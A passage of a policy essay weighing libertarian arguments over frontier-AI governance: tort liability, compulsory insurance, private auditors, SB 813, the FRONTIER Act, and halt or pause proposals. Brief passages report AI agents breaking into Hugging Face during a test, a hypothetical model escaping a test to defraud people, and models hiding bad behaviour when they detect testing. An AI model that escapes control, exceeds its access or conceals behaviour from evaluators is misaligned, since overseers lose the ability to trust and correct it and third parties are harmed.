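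A developer might also learn to prevent lawsuits without preventing catastrophes. It could train its clinical-trial system to recruit honestly but leave in place the tendencies that would make the system dangerous if it had more power. Weil acknowledges this problem in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and wants punitive damages to depend heavily on how closely each injury is connected with the larger risk. That would divide the damages among plaintiffs better, but a developer that eliminated every compensable accident would still pay none.

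### Insurance before deployment

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance before deploying a potentially dangerous system, and more capable systems would need more coverage. A developer couldn't deploy unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or investors to put up enough of their own money. This would provide money for victims. It would also check the judgment of executives who think the danger is imaginary, because an insurer would be more cautious if it had to pay for underestimating the risk.

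Weil believes the largest policies now available cover about $10 billion, or 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. Even if a near miss were certain, such a policy would cover only an eighth of the $80 billion. In his paper, Weil supposed that insurers might cover as much as $1 trillion. He would start with a lower limit and raise it for any developer that could buy more coverage.

A sympathetic post on the blog Bayesian Investor, also called *Foom Liability* (2023), recommends requiring $10 billion to $100 billion of insurance cover. The blogger guesses that this would provide about a tenth of the ideal incentive. He still likes the idea because he worries most about overconfident developers, who might dismiss the risk of extinction but would respond to the price of insuring against a medium-sized accident. If countries agreed on such a rule, he sees a 5 per cent chance that it would become a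 permanent ban, a 55 per cent chance that it would become a leaky ban, and a 10 per cent chance of the result he hopes for, a short delay and more safety research. These are one blogger's intuitions, but they suggest that an insurance requirement could end up much closer to a ban than its free-market supporters intend.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours a narrower rule that would make the developer alone strictly liable, up to a cap, for certain catastrophic accidents. A cap makes a risk easier to insure, but it also leaves the developer with no financial reason to prevent damage beyond the cap, which is why Weil rejects a similar arrangement used for nuclear power.

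### Paying everyone in advance

Soares argues that libertarians can object to dangerous AI development without abandoning their principles. He considers a gamble a kind of theft if the developer keeps the profits when it succeeds and other people die when it fails. Ordinary insurance would not solve this, because a policy that can never pay out would cost almost nothing. He therefore proposes *apocalypse insurance*, under which a developer would pay everyone it puts at risk before taking the risk.

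For a one-in-a-million risk, the developer would pay each person $10 in advance. The total is the same $80 billion, but nobody has to wait for a near miss to be paid, and the developer can't avoid paying by going bankrupt later. Nozick thought this policy was the fairest and the most cumbersome.

The price rises with the risk. At one in 1,000, the developer would owe each person $10,000, or $80 trillion altogether. A company worth $500 billion couldn't afford any risk above one in 160,000. Soares would let developers borrow against their future success, but few lenders could supply that much. Since he thinks the actual danger is very large, his insurance would in practice stop the most advanced development.

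The payment also isn't a trade unless people agree to it. Some would accept $10 for a one-in-a-million risk of death, but others would refuse any amount and so block the project, unless somebody imposed a price on them. Soares says he hasn't worked out a full scheme and doubts the world could run one, so he asks governments to halt development instead.

### Centrepiece or gap-filler

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes tort law as a way to fill the gap until Congress passes proper regulation, and as a useful supplement afterwards. Weil replied that tort law should be the centrepiece of AI governance. Both sides see some of the same advantages in courts. A court can judge a developer's precautions after seeing what went wrong, and a company will find it harder to win over judges in 50 states than a single agency.

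But they think lawsuits miss too much. A woman whose bank password is stolen may never discover that an AI system helped the thief. Judges sometimes limit a company's liability simply because the damage is enormous. Most viable claims settle, so courts may take many years to establish what the law requires. Weil accepts several gaps himself. He thinks open models may need direct regulation and developers may need government help against foreign hackers. Without a treaty, American judgments also have little force against a Chinese developer. The remaining dispute is mainly over the largest harms, for which Weil relies on near-miss damages and they rely on rules.

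In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) objects to strict liability because developers don't capture all the benefits of their models. Suppose a model helps attackers do $2 billion of damage but helps defenders prevent $5 billion, and its developer earns $1 billion. Under strict liability for misuse, the developer could lose $1 billion by releasing it, even though society would be $3 billion better off before counting the profit. A court applying negligence law could take the benefits into account. Weil would rather subsidise the benefits separately. That would work if officials could estimate them, but it would give the state another price to set.

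Ramakrishnan also warns that heavy liability may discourage developers from looking for dangers. A company that tests its model for a tendency to deceive may be producing evidence for a future plaintiff. Weil's standard includes what a developer should have known, which makes it harder to plead ignorance, but a jury can't easily know what the missing tests would have found. Developers would also be far more tempted to keep quiet about a near miss if disclosing it might cost them billions.

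A company that expects to lose everything in court may also become more reckless. A developer worth $100 billion that faces a near-certain judgment of $300 billion could start a dangerous project with a 10 per cent chance of earning $400 billion. If the project fails, the shareholders are no worse off, because they were about to lose the company anyway. Ramakrishnan suggests making directors personally liable in some cases, and making developers pay extra damages if they didn't hire independent inspectors. He doubts such changes would be enough, and concludes that outsiders need legal power to check developers before harm occurs.

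Frazier, who opposes much AI regulation, doubts the courts for other reasons. According to Weil, Frazier argues that judges and state governments lack the technical expertise to apply liability consistently, and that differing state rules would burden small developers most. Weil replies that strict liability doesn't prescribe precautions that could vary from state to state. That is true, but damages could still vary. If juries in one state awarded $8 trillion for a near miss and juries elsewhere awarded nothing, developers would have to plan for the harshest state, and its jurors would in effect be making national policy.

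Ball recognises in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that tort liability is already America's default way of governing frontier AI. He objects to judges and juries second-guessing the design of algorithms. Strict liability would answer part of his objection, since juries wouldn't have to decide whether a design was reasonable. But near-miss damages would strengthen the rest of it, because juries would have to estimate how likely a system had been to cause a catastrophe, which is harder than deciding whether the developer should have added a safeguard.

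### Who sets the probability

Heavier liability is a free-market policy in the sense that developers choose their own precautions. They can compete to find cheaper precautions, and a developer that makes its system safer pays less in damages. Similarly, free-market economists have often preferred charging factories for pollution to telling them which filters to install.

No market sets the charge for risking human extinction, so someone has to. Weil would leave this to juries after they had heard from rival experts, while Hanson would have legislators choose *M* and *F*. If each life is valued the same in both cases, the charge is $80 million for a one-in-a-billion risk and $80 trillion for a one-in-1,000 risk. A large developer could easily pay the first, but the second would bankrupt it. People who disagree about whether to regulate AI would probably disagree about the charge for the same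 reasons.

Weil argues that liability works even when people disagree about the danger, because companies pay according to the injuries that actually happen. That is a good argument for compensatory damages, but not for punitive damages for extinction, which never appears among those injuries. His better reply is that every policy, including doing nothing, relies on some estimate of the risk. Regulators also have to decide before anything has gone wrong which precautions to require, whereas a jury would at least know how one system had failed.

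He also thinks juries can make large mistakes without distorting the incentive, provided they are right on average. This is less reassuring when an award could bankrupt the company. Suppose the right award is $400 billion, but half of all juries award nothing and the other half award $800 billion. The average award is right, but a company worth $500 billion expects to pay only $250 billion, because it can't pay the larger award in full.

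Compulsory insurance is a form of ex ante regulation, because a regulator would decide how much cover each system needed and a developer without it couldn't deploy. Weil calls it a hybrid. A follower of Rothbard would reject both the insurance requirement and the near-miss damages, since each penalises a company for harm that hasn't happened. A classical liberal could accept both more easily, as she accepts compulsory insurance for drivers.

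Insurers could put something close to a market price on AI risk, because they lose money when they underestimate it. But they can do this only for losses they are able to cover, currently up to about $10 billion. Jurors, legislators or regulators would have to estimate the risk of larger losses, and they don't lose their own money if they get it wrong.

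## The case for narrow regulation of catastrophic risk

Dean Ball opposes laws on algorithmic discrimination, algorithmic pricing and misinformation, and he would repeal whole areas of existing law to let robots and driverless cars spread faster. But he wants the state to regulate frontier AI developers for one purpose, preventing people from causing catastrophes with AI. He doubts existential risk and doesn't base his case on it. Like Weil, he thinks companies have too little reason to prevent a loss they could never pay for. Weil wants juries to put a price on the danger, but Ball would rather have experts check a developer's precautions before anything goes wrong.

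### Ball's four reasons

Ball set out his reasons in Hyperdimensional in May 2026. The most obvious is that catastrophes kill many people, which is a good reason to want to prevent them but doesn't show that regulation would help.

Ball also argues that people have a state partly to defend them, so a danger on this scale is the state's business. Even believers in the minimal state accept an army, but they could answer that an army fights attackers, whereas Ball wants rules for companies that have attacked nobody. He had addressed a similar objection in his 2025 paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Suppose criminals use AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds in a day. If the law punishes only the criminals, the police have to pursue every case, while the developer that could have blocked the frauds at the source has little duty to do so. Ball thinks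 it unjust to leave that whole burden to taxpayers. The argument is stronger for an engineered virus, because arresting whoever released it wouldn't stop it from spreading.

His economic reason is that developers are judgment-proof when the damage they cause exceeds what they are worth. A company worth $800 billion loses no more from causing a cyberattack that does $5 trillion in damage than from causing one that does $800 billion.

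He thinks the most important reason may be that the security services will try to take control of AI models once the models can serve as weapons. He sees an early sign of this in a dispute between the Department of War and the developer Anthropic. He fears that the state would end up with a monopoly on advanced AI, which would give it an unprecedented instrument of tyranny and deprive everyone else of the technology's benefits. He tells libertarians that denying the danger will at best gain them a little time, and that they would do better to define the state's role narrowly while they still can.

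Ball quotes the free-market economist Tyler Cowen, who wants "sustainable methods of perpetual interference". These would make AI somewhat safer and give governments some control, and the feeling of control, without giving them too much. The reasoning seems to be that officials who can already see what developers are doing are less likely to panic and seize the technology.

This argument can persuade even someone who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe, because it requires only that officials believe in the danger. Events have partly supported it. Soon after Ball's essay appeared, President Trump signed an executive order that, according to the privacy association IAPP, signalled a move towards overseeing the most powerful models, at least where national security was involved. But the order also showed that a president can act before Congress has set any limits.

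### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Ball opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the most expensive AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Ball's paper criticises the bill for relying on negligence law. If a customer misused a model to cause a disaster, a jury would have decided afterwards how careful the developer should have been. Ball thinks this is the wrong way to treat a technology that people will use for almost everything, just as people can't sue the phone company when a swindler cheats thousands of them by telephone.

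Ball illustrates the point with a story in which humans are still more or less apes. One of them finds a spring whose water gives full human intelligence to anyone who drinks it, fences it off, and sells the water. Ball writes that the business wouldn't last long if the finder had to pay for everything anyone ever did with that intelligence.

The story is a good argument against unlimited liability, but negligence law is narrower. A court would ask whether the seller had taken reasonable care, for instance by turning away a customer who said he wanted to poison the tribe. The comparison with telephones also has a weakness, because a phone line gives a swindler little new skill, whereas an AI model might teach an amateur to make a weapon.

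Ball later supported SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025. The law requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. Developers choose their own precautions, so the law largely avoids Hayek's objection that officials know too little.

A transparency law also makes it harder for developers to abandon their safety commitments. A developer that publishes a safeguard in its framework and then drops it without saying so has broken the law. But a developer can comply by publishing a weak plan and following it, so someone has to judge whether the plan is good enough. Ball wants private experts to do this.

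### Rules for companies rather than models

Many proposals for regulating frontier AI apply to any model that took more than a certain amount of computing power to train. Ball thinks the law should apply to companies instead. Computing gets cheaper, so a threshold that only the richest developers cross today will cover much smaller firms in a few years. Companies also change their models almost every week, which makes it hard to decide when a changed model counts as a new one.

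New methods can also cause a threshold to miss models it should cover. Around the end of 2024, developers learned to make models much better at reasoning by giving them extra training after the main training run. Ball says many thresholds written before then would have missed these models, although they were plainly among the most advanced in the world.

A rule for companies can cover a developer's security, its internal procedures and the models it never releases. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a rule that applied only to publicly released models might not have covered them. Companies are also easier for the state to find than software. Only a few firms train frontier models, and Ball wants the law to leave everyone else alone.

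Ball lists precautions that only the developer can take. The developer can check its training data for hidden vulnerabilities, watch for customers making illegal requests, and let the government test a model for national security risks before release. Developers could save money by sharing what they learn, but competitors who exchange information risk an antitrust investigation. Ball therefore sees a use for a trusted intermediary that can pass safety information between them.

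### How private governance would work

Under Ball's plan, a legislature would create a commission that included officials with technical expertise, such as the head of the federal standards institute, and outside members such as academics. The commission would license private bodies that had shown technical skill and independence from the AI industry. Each body would write its own safety and security standards.

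Developers could choose whether to join one of these bodies. If a developer joined, the body would audit it every year and certify it if it met the standards. In return, victims could not sue the developer in tort for harm that other people caused by misusing its models.

Under Ball's proposal, if a criminal used a certified developer's model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the criminal but not the developer, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the developer's own agents attacked the hospital during an internal test, the hospital could still sue the developer. The protection would therefore not have covered OpenAI for the break-in at Hugging Face. Ball's paper, published over a year before the break-in, used a similar example, in which an OpenAI model escapes from a test and starts defrauding people online.

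Developers might flock to the most lenient body, and Ball proposes a harsh remedy. If the commission finds that a private body has been negligent, it can revoke the body's licence, and every developer that the body certified loses its legal protection. Suppose the protection is worth $500 million to a developer, and a lenient body would save it $20 million a year. The developer should choose a stricter body if it thinks the yearly chance of losing the protection through another member's disaster is above 4 per cent. If it thinks the chance is only 1 per cent, the lenient body is still the better deal. The commission might also hesitate to punish a body that had certified all the largest developers, because doing so would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once.

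Ball prefers private bodies to a government agency. He asks why people who dislike monopolies assume that regulation should be one. If several bodies competed, one might specialise in open models and another in agents, and each could try new methods, such as using AI to monitor AI. He also doubts that Congress would pay for a good agency. Both parties support controls on exporting advanced chips to China, yet the bureau that enforces them lacks money and uses outdated computers.

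A single regulator would also attract lobbyists. AI companies might influence it, and so might lawyers, doctors, teachers and other professionals whose work AI threatens. These professionals could, for example, press for a rule requiring a licensed professional to review an AI system's answers. Ball accepts that these groups have every right to argue for their interests, but thinks they should make their case to elected legislators.

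He says companies have too little reason to prevent catastrophes, yet his plan would remove one of the reasons they have, so the audits would have to be good enough to make up for it. In one variation, full protection from lawsuits would cover only smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million. Above that level, the developer would get no protection, or the court would presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. If the protection ended at $500 million, a large developer would still have to worry about lawsuits over losses of a few billion dollars, which it could pay. The audits would matter most for losses greater than the company's value.

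### What legislators did with the idea

California's SB 813 was at first close to Ball's plan. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names the bill's source as Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), the March 2025 version gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which records the bill's successive versions, also includes a weaker protection, under which a court would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care.

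Neither protection survived in the text that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces. The law requires a state agency to set up a system by 2028 for designating *independent verification organisations*, private bodies with expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one. If somebody sues a developer, the fact that it had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

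Without the protection, developers have much less reason to volunteer. Ball expects certification to help them sell to banks and other cautious customers, and that may be enough for some. But a victim's lawyers might use a critical audit against the developer, which could deter the companies that most need an audit.

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. The state will open a register of AI auditors by 2029, after which nobody may sell a covered AI audit without registering, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must not have financial or business ties that would compromise their independence. An earlier version would have barred them from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. Free-market economists often complain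 that licensing rules protect established professionals from competition. The register could do the same if registration became expensive, though an open register is milder than a limit on the number of auditors.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require large frontier AI developers to have an independent auditor check their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Developers' published frameworks must also cover the risks from models they use only internally (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

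The federal FRONTIER Act would go further. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026 with four other members. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into three groups:

- A *frontier developer* has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or has started to. It must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the Department of Commerce about critical safety incidents.
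- A *large* frontier developer also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It must publish a safety framework and hire an outsider every year to check that it follows the framework.
- A *very large* frontier developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions are adequate.

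Daniel King supports the bill and works at the Foundation for American Innovation, where Ball is a senior fellow. He compares the yearly audit to checking that a student has answered the essay question, and the licensed verifier's harder job to deciding whether the essay's argument is sound. The verifier would report to the company and the government every six months. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or deployment if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

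| | Does the developer have to take part? | What does the outsider check? | What does the developer gain by passing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's 2025 plan | No | Whether it meets a private body's standards | Protection from tort claims over other people's misuse |
| California's SB 813 | No | The risks of its AI systems | Evidence it can use in court |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, if large | Whether it complies with its safety duties | It meets a legal duty |
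| FRONTIER Act | Yes, if large or very large | Whether it follows its framework and, if it is very large, whether its precautions are adequate | It meets a legal duty |

An earlier federal draft would have protected verifiers from liability, according to IAPP. King's account of the bill Obernolte and Trahan introduced mentions no protection for developers.

Legislators have therefore kept Ball's private inspectors and mostly dropped his bargain. The bargain made his plan attractive to people who dislike compulsion, because it gave developers a reason to volunteer for inspection. Without it, a legislature has to rely on developers' concern for their reputations, as California does, or require inspection, as Illinois does.

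The FRONTIER Act also departs from Ball's idea of catastrophe by covering harm from a model that escapes its developer's control, as well as harm from misuse. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody gets hurt, so a developer whose agents escaped from a test would presumably have to report it. This reporting requirement fills a gap in tort law, since courts can do little about a near miss.

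The bill's standard for adequate precautions is less precise. It requires enough protection that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the size and probability of both. Posner made the same sort of calculation for the particle collider. Two honest verifiers could easily differ tenfold in their estimates of a catastrophe's probability, and that can change the result. Suppose a model offers $20 billion in benefits and might cause a $10 trillion catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. If the chance is one in 100, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails.

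### Who pays the verifier

A verifier's customers are the companies it judges. Stout compares verifiers with credit-rating agencies, which gave excellent ratings to many mortgage investments that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. The banks that created those investments paid for the ratings, and a bank that disliked one agency's opinion could try another. Stout grants that verification seemed to push companies to deal with underlying problems in simulations, but he thinks real verifiers would struggle to stay independent.

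SB 813 lets a verifier charge the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. That rule wouldn't stop a developer from paying a strict verifier in full and hiring a more lenient one the next year. The FRONTIER Act has a stronger safeguard, which requires the government to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out to have inadequate protection, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and the developer had failed to act.

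Even this threat may be weak when disasters are rare. If a lax verifier's clients had a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year, the verifier would have about a 90 per cent chance of collecting fees for ten years without one. Officials would have to catch it through smaller incidents or by repeating some of its tests. A legislature could also have officials assign verifiers to developers at random and pay them from a levy on the industry. This would stop developers from shopping for a lenient verifier, but it would also end the competition for customers that Ball relies on to keep audits cheap and inventive.

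More broadly, Stout thinks the plan merely reorganises state oversight around a new set of intermediaries, because a verifier needs a licence, access to a company's secrets and the power to withdraw its approval. Ball might not dispute this. He calls his plan a hybrid, and he wants private institutions between the state and the developers because he expects the state to be involved anyway.

### Private bodies with public power

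Some supporters of private governance want to copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision. In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, written for the Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) doubts that the Constitution allows this. Most stockbrokers can hardly work without belonging to FINRA, so expulsion can end a firm's business. If federal law required developers to get a private body's approval before releasing a model, a refusal could wipe out years of research and billions of dollars.

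Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) explains the rule Frazier has in mind, which is that the federal government may ask private parties for help but may not give them governmental authority without supervising them. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, raises the separate problem that nobody at FINRA has gone through the appointment process, often including Senate consent, that the Constitution requires for officers who exercise executive power.

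These objections have little force against Ball's original plan. A developer that failed its audit, or never had one, could still sell its models and would only go without a legal protection that other companies also lack. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd*, which defends a FINRA for AI, also proposes starting with voluntary membership and says the constitutional question arises when membership becomes compulsory. State laws such as SB 813 are also safer, because these doctrines mainly limit the federal government.

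The FRONTIER Act is more vulnerable to Frazier's objection, since it forces very large developers to hire a verifier. Its supporters can reply that the verifier mostly tests and reports, while a government official decides whether to suspend a model. But applicants for a verifier's licence must also explain how they would prescribe corrective action. If developers had to obey those prescriptions and couldn't appeal to an official, the objection would be strong.

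Stout's and Frazier's worries are hard to address together without strengthening the state. If officials supervised the verifiers more closely, lax ones would be easier to catch and the scheme would be easier to defend on constitutional grounds. But closer supervision would also reduce the distance between the state and the developers that Ball wanted private bodies to create.

In *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, Frazier (2026) would allow new institutions only for clear market failures and for cases where legal uncertainty is holding back important development. Ball could reply that a catastrophe costing more than the responsible company is worth is about as clear a market failure as there is.

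### Developers with reasons to stay out

Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, supports Ball's general approach but sees three problems with the plan. The most serious is that a developer that believes it is about to release a world-changing system could refuse to join a private body, because it would hardly care about lawsuits that might reach court years later in a completely different society. Leicht admits that this case is unlikely, but he thinks many of the worst outcomes would come from cases like it.

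King concludes that the government would still need to be able to step in before a model's release. It would have to employ people who understood frontier models, duplicating much of the private bodies' work. Worse, if private bodies handled the everyday problems, politicians might let the government's expertise decline. The FRONTIER Act partly deals with this, because the largest developers couldn't opt out and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a dangerous model. King also wants Congress to fund the government's AI testing centre generously.

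Leicht also worries that a government might decide the most advanced models are too sensitive for private inspectors to see, and exempt favoured developers from inspection. Or it might require inspectors to have such expensive security that only a few could afford it. Either way, officials would regain much of the control that Ball wanted to spread around. Ball himself expects the security services to take a strong interest in these models, which would make this outcome more likely.

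Leicht also objects that Ball's plan depends on a bad liability system. Developers would join private bodies to escape lawsuits, so the plan works best if they keep fearing lawsuits. Ball rejects the present system, which he has described as a casino, but his plan would keep it for every other new technology and for any developer that lost its certificate. Leicht is right that a choice between inspection and ruinous lawsuits isn't entirely free, but developers already face the threat of those lawsuits, and Ball's plan would give them a way to avoid it.

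### Whether a narrow power stays narrow

Most libertarians will worry that a small regulator won't stay small. Ball's own paper gives an example. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China and promised a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict control over a few products. Smuggling and loopholes soon undermined the restrictions. Little more than two years later, the administration was trying to regulate the spread of advanced chips and models around the world. Each extension helped to enforce the one before, so the controls could grow without anyone being dishonest.

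Ball tries to prevent the same thing by limiting the commission's powers. It could license private bodies, investigate them and revoke their licences, but it couldn't write general rules. It could consider only the kinds of harm covered by the legal protection, so an official who wanted to add algorithmic bias would have to ask the legislature. The FRONTIER Act gives officials more discretion, since a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them every year.

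The bill has an unusual restraint that lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. Officials alone could therefore reduce the number of companies the law covers but not increase it. King, one of the bill's strongest supporters, already wants to change this. He argues that better methods may let a developer build a dangerous model with less computing power, and that a research company might spend $10 billion before it earned any revenue. Both are sensible points about safety, but they also show how a narrow law can come under pressure to expand before it passes.

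Criticism can also shrink a bill, as when Obernolte and Trahan cut down an earlier draft of nearly 300 pages. But their bill still defines catastrophic risk broadly, to include a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. A bad train crash or factory fire can do that, while the harms that make ordinary law inadequate are thousands of times larger. A higher threshold would fit Ball's argument better, though inspectors might learn more from looking for medium-sized failures too.

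Ball's main defence of a narrow law is that officials will interfere with frontier AI whether or not Congress passes one, so the realistic choice is between limited powers and improvised ones. That is plausible, but a law limits the state only if it forbids officials to do something. Requiring companies to hire verifiers wouldn't by itself stop the Department of War from demanding a developer's models, and the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. To get the protection he wants against the security services, Ball would need explicit limits on when officials may seize, restrict or monopolise a model, and courts willing to enforce those limits during an emergency.

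## The case for halting or capping frontier development, argued from liberty

Ball opposes bans, but a few people who like markets as much as he does want governments to stop the most advanced AI development, or at least to be able to stop it. They make an exception for *superintelligence*, an AI system far more capable than any human at almost every mental task.

The exception is consistent with a common libertarian complaint about regulation, which is that it slows new technology and makes it more expensive. Someone who opposes regulation for that reason has no such objection to a rule that delays a technology she expects to kill her. She can still think officials are clumsy, because she only needs them to slow development.

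### Who makes the exception

Yudkowsky still counts himself among the "old-school classical Heinlein liberaltarians", after the science-fiction novelist Robert Heinlein. In the 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he recalls learning as a child that every tax rests on the threat of a gun. He still believes this, but he now sees an important difference between the state's force and a bandit's, because a taxpayer can learn the rules and avoid the gun by paying, while a bandit's victim can't predict when the bandit will come.

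He would match the law to the reach of the harm. If a product endangers only customers who understand the danger, the risk is a matter between them and the company. Cigarette smoke can hurt people standing nearby, so cities can try different laws and people can choose where to live. A product that could kill people on the other side of the planet requires a treaty.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, has long argued for fewer restrictions on housing, energy, transport and everyday uses of AI. In October 2025 he signed a statement against superintelligence from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. His article *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* argues that nobody should build superintelligence until the risk of it killing everyone is very low, though not necessarily zero. He reverses the presumption of liberty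 for this one technology, since builders would have to justify going ahead.

He doesn't want to stop AI in general. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he defends a July 2026 open letter and says most of its signatories want progress at least as fast as their opponents do. He quotes Daniel Eth's comparison with a car, in which pausing means braking and pacing means declining to attach a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour.

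Vitalik Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a digital-currency network with no central operator. In *d/acc* (2025), he places his outlook in the classical liberal tradition and wants people to be free from interference by neighbours, governments and superintelligent machines. He would speed up technologies that help people defend themselves without handing power to a central authority, such as air filters, open-source vaccines and more secure software. Critics told him that these might take decades, while superintelligence might arrive within a few years, so he considered what he would support if the danger were high and time were short.

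### The argument from self-defence

A libertarian could put the case for limits in four premises:

1. Building superintelligence with anything like today's methods would put everyone at grave risk of death, and almost nobody has consented to that.
2. If it went wrong, nobody would be left to pay compensation or to receive it.
3. Using force against someone who creates such a danger is defence, not aggression.
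4. No private party can supply this defence alone.

If all four are true, governments may forbid the project for the same reason that they may stop an armed attack.

The second premise is hard to dispute when the harm is extinction. Rothbard would reject the third, since training a model isn't an overt attack on anyone. Other libertarians can accept it, but they then face Nozick's problem of deciding how large a risk must be before it violates rights. They don't need an exact threshold if the risk is very high, just as anyone may knock away a revolver with bullets in four of its six chambers without first settling on one.

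So the argument depends mainly on the probability in the first premise. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME in 2023 that he and many other researchers thought the most likely result was that everyone would die. Someone who agrees with him will find the rest of the argument easy to accept. But if the risk were one in a billion, the same reasoning would forbid much of ordinary industry. Ball shares many of Yudkowsky's political instincts and opposes a halt largely because he doubts the danger.

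In his essay, Yudkowsky expects attempts to control a superintelligence to fail, because people may get no second try and methods that control a weaker system may not control a stronger one. He also says the latest models can usually tell when they are being tested and may try to hide bad behaviour. These are good reasons to distrust a clean test record, but uncertainty about whether safeguards will work doesn't establish that everyone's death is the most likely result.

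A person who thinks mainly about consequences could support a halt at a much lower probability. Suppose a two-year halt delayed new medicines and so caused 20 million deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved would equal those deaths if the halt reduced the chance of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point. Someone who put that chance at 5 per cent could favour the halt if it removed a twentieth of the risk.

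But the halt would have to reduce the danger, not just postpone it. If developers kept improving their methods and stockpiled chips during the halt, they might advance in a sudden jump once it ended, leaving less time to notice problems.

### Why nobody can do it alone

Yudkowsky defends the fourth premise by arguing that AI companies and researchers are replaceable. If the head of Google DeepMind decided to close it, he says, Google would replace him. If one company disappeared, others would buy the chips it had planned to use. Preventing one coal-fired power station helps the climate a little, but stopping 5 per cent of AI research would only delay the same outcome slightly, rather than save 5 per cent of the people at risk.

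A country acting alone has the same problem, since a superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people everywhere. Yudkowsky made this point to supporters of a proposed national ban on new data centres, who later added a rule against exporting AI chips to countries without similar restrictions.

A vigilante might invoke the third premise to justify violence, on the grounds that stopping a dangerous project is defence. Yudkowsky replies that attacking one executive or building wouldn't stop the industry and would discredit the people trying to restrain it. He made the same point about the man who threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He also thinks force should come only from a few sources whose rules people can learn.

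One reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but denied that states reliably provide it. Governments often make exceptions to their own rules, for instance by choosing whom to prosecute. Libertarians have good reason to worry about this when deciding how much power the enforcer of any halt should have.

### A treaty or a switch

Yudkowsky wants a treaty that would gather the expensive chips used to train and run large AI systems into a limited number of data centres, where people could use them only under international supervision. If a country built a secret data centre and refused to close it, the treaty's members would destroy the data centre with conventional weapons. He would apply this even to North Korea, which may have about 50 nuclear bombs. He doubts North Korea would retaliate with them but would accept the risk.

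An air strike on a data centre would be much harder to justify as self-defence than a fine. It could kill cleaners and guards who had endangered nobody, and it could start a war. Someone who thought the data centre would probably kill everyone might accept both dangers, but someone who put that risk at one in 10,000 might reasonably fear the war more.

Buterin would begin with liability, first for users, because they decide what to do with a system. This would push developers towards tools that do what their users intend. Many users couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe, so he would also hold liable the companies that build models or offer them as a service. More unusually, he suggests extending liability to the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks to cause one. If an agent took over a warehouse's computers and used them to disable a city's hospitals, the warehouse's owner might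 have to pay. The threat of liability would encourage better security, but it could also punish an owner who was a victim of the same attack.

If liability weren't enough, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. A training run that now takes three months would take between two and a half and 25 years if the developer's computing power fell by the same proportion.

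For the switch, he suggests that manufacturers could build a lock into industrial AI chips but not into laptops. To keep running, the chips would need digital signatures every week from all three of a set of major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. The signatures would work on every chip, so the bodies couldn't keep one company's machines running while stopping everyone else's.

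Developers could carry on almost as usual until an emergency. According to Asianet Newsable's *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*, Buterin preferred this kind of pause button to the halt on building large data centres that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in December 2025. In *d/acc*, he calls both liability and the pause button temporary stopgaps, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. He wants people to build defences in the meantime.

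### Whether inspectors could find a violation

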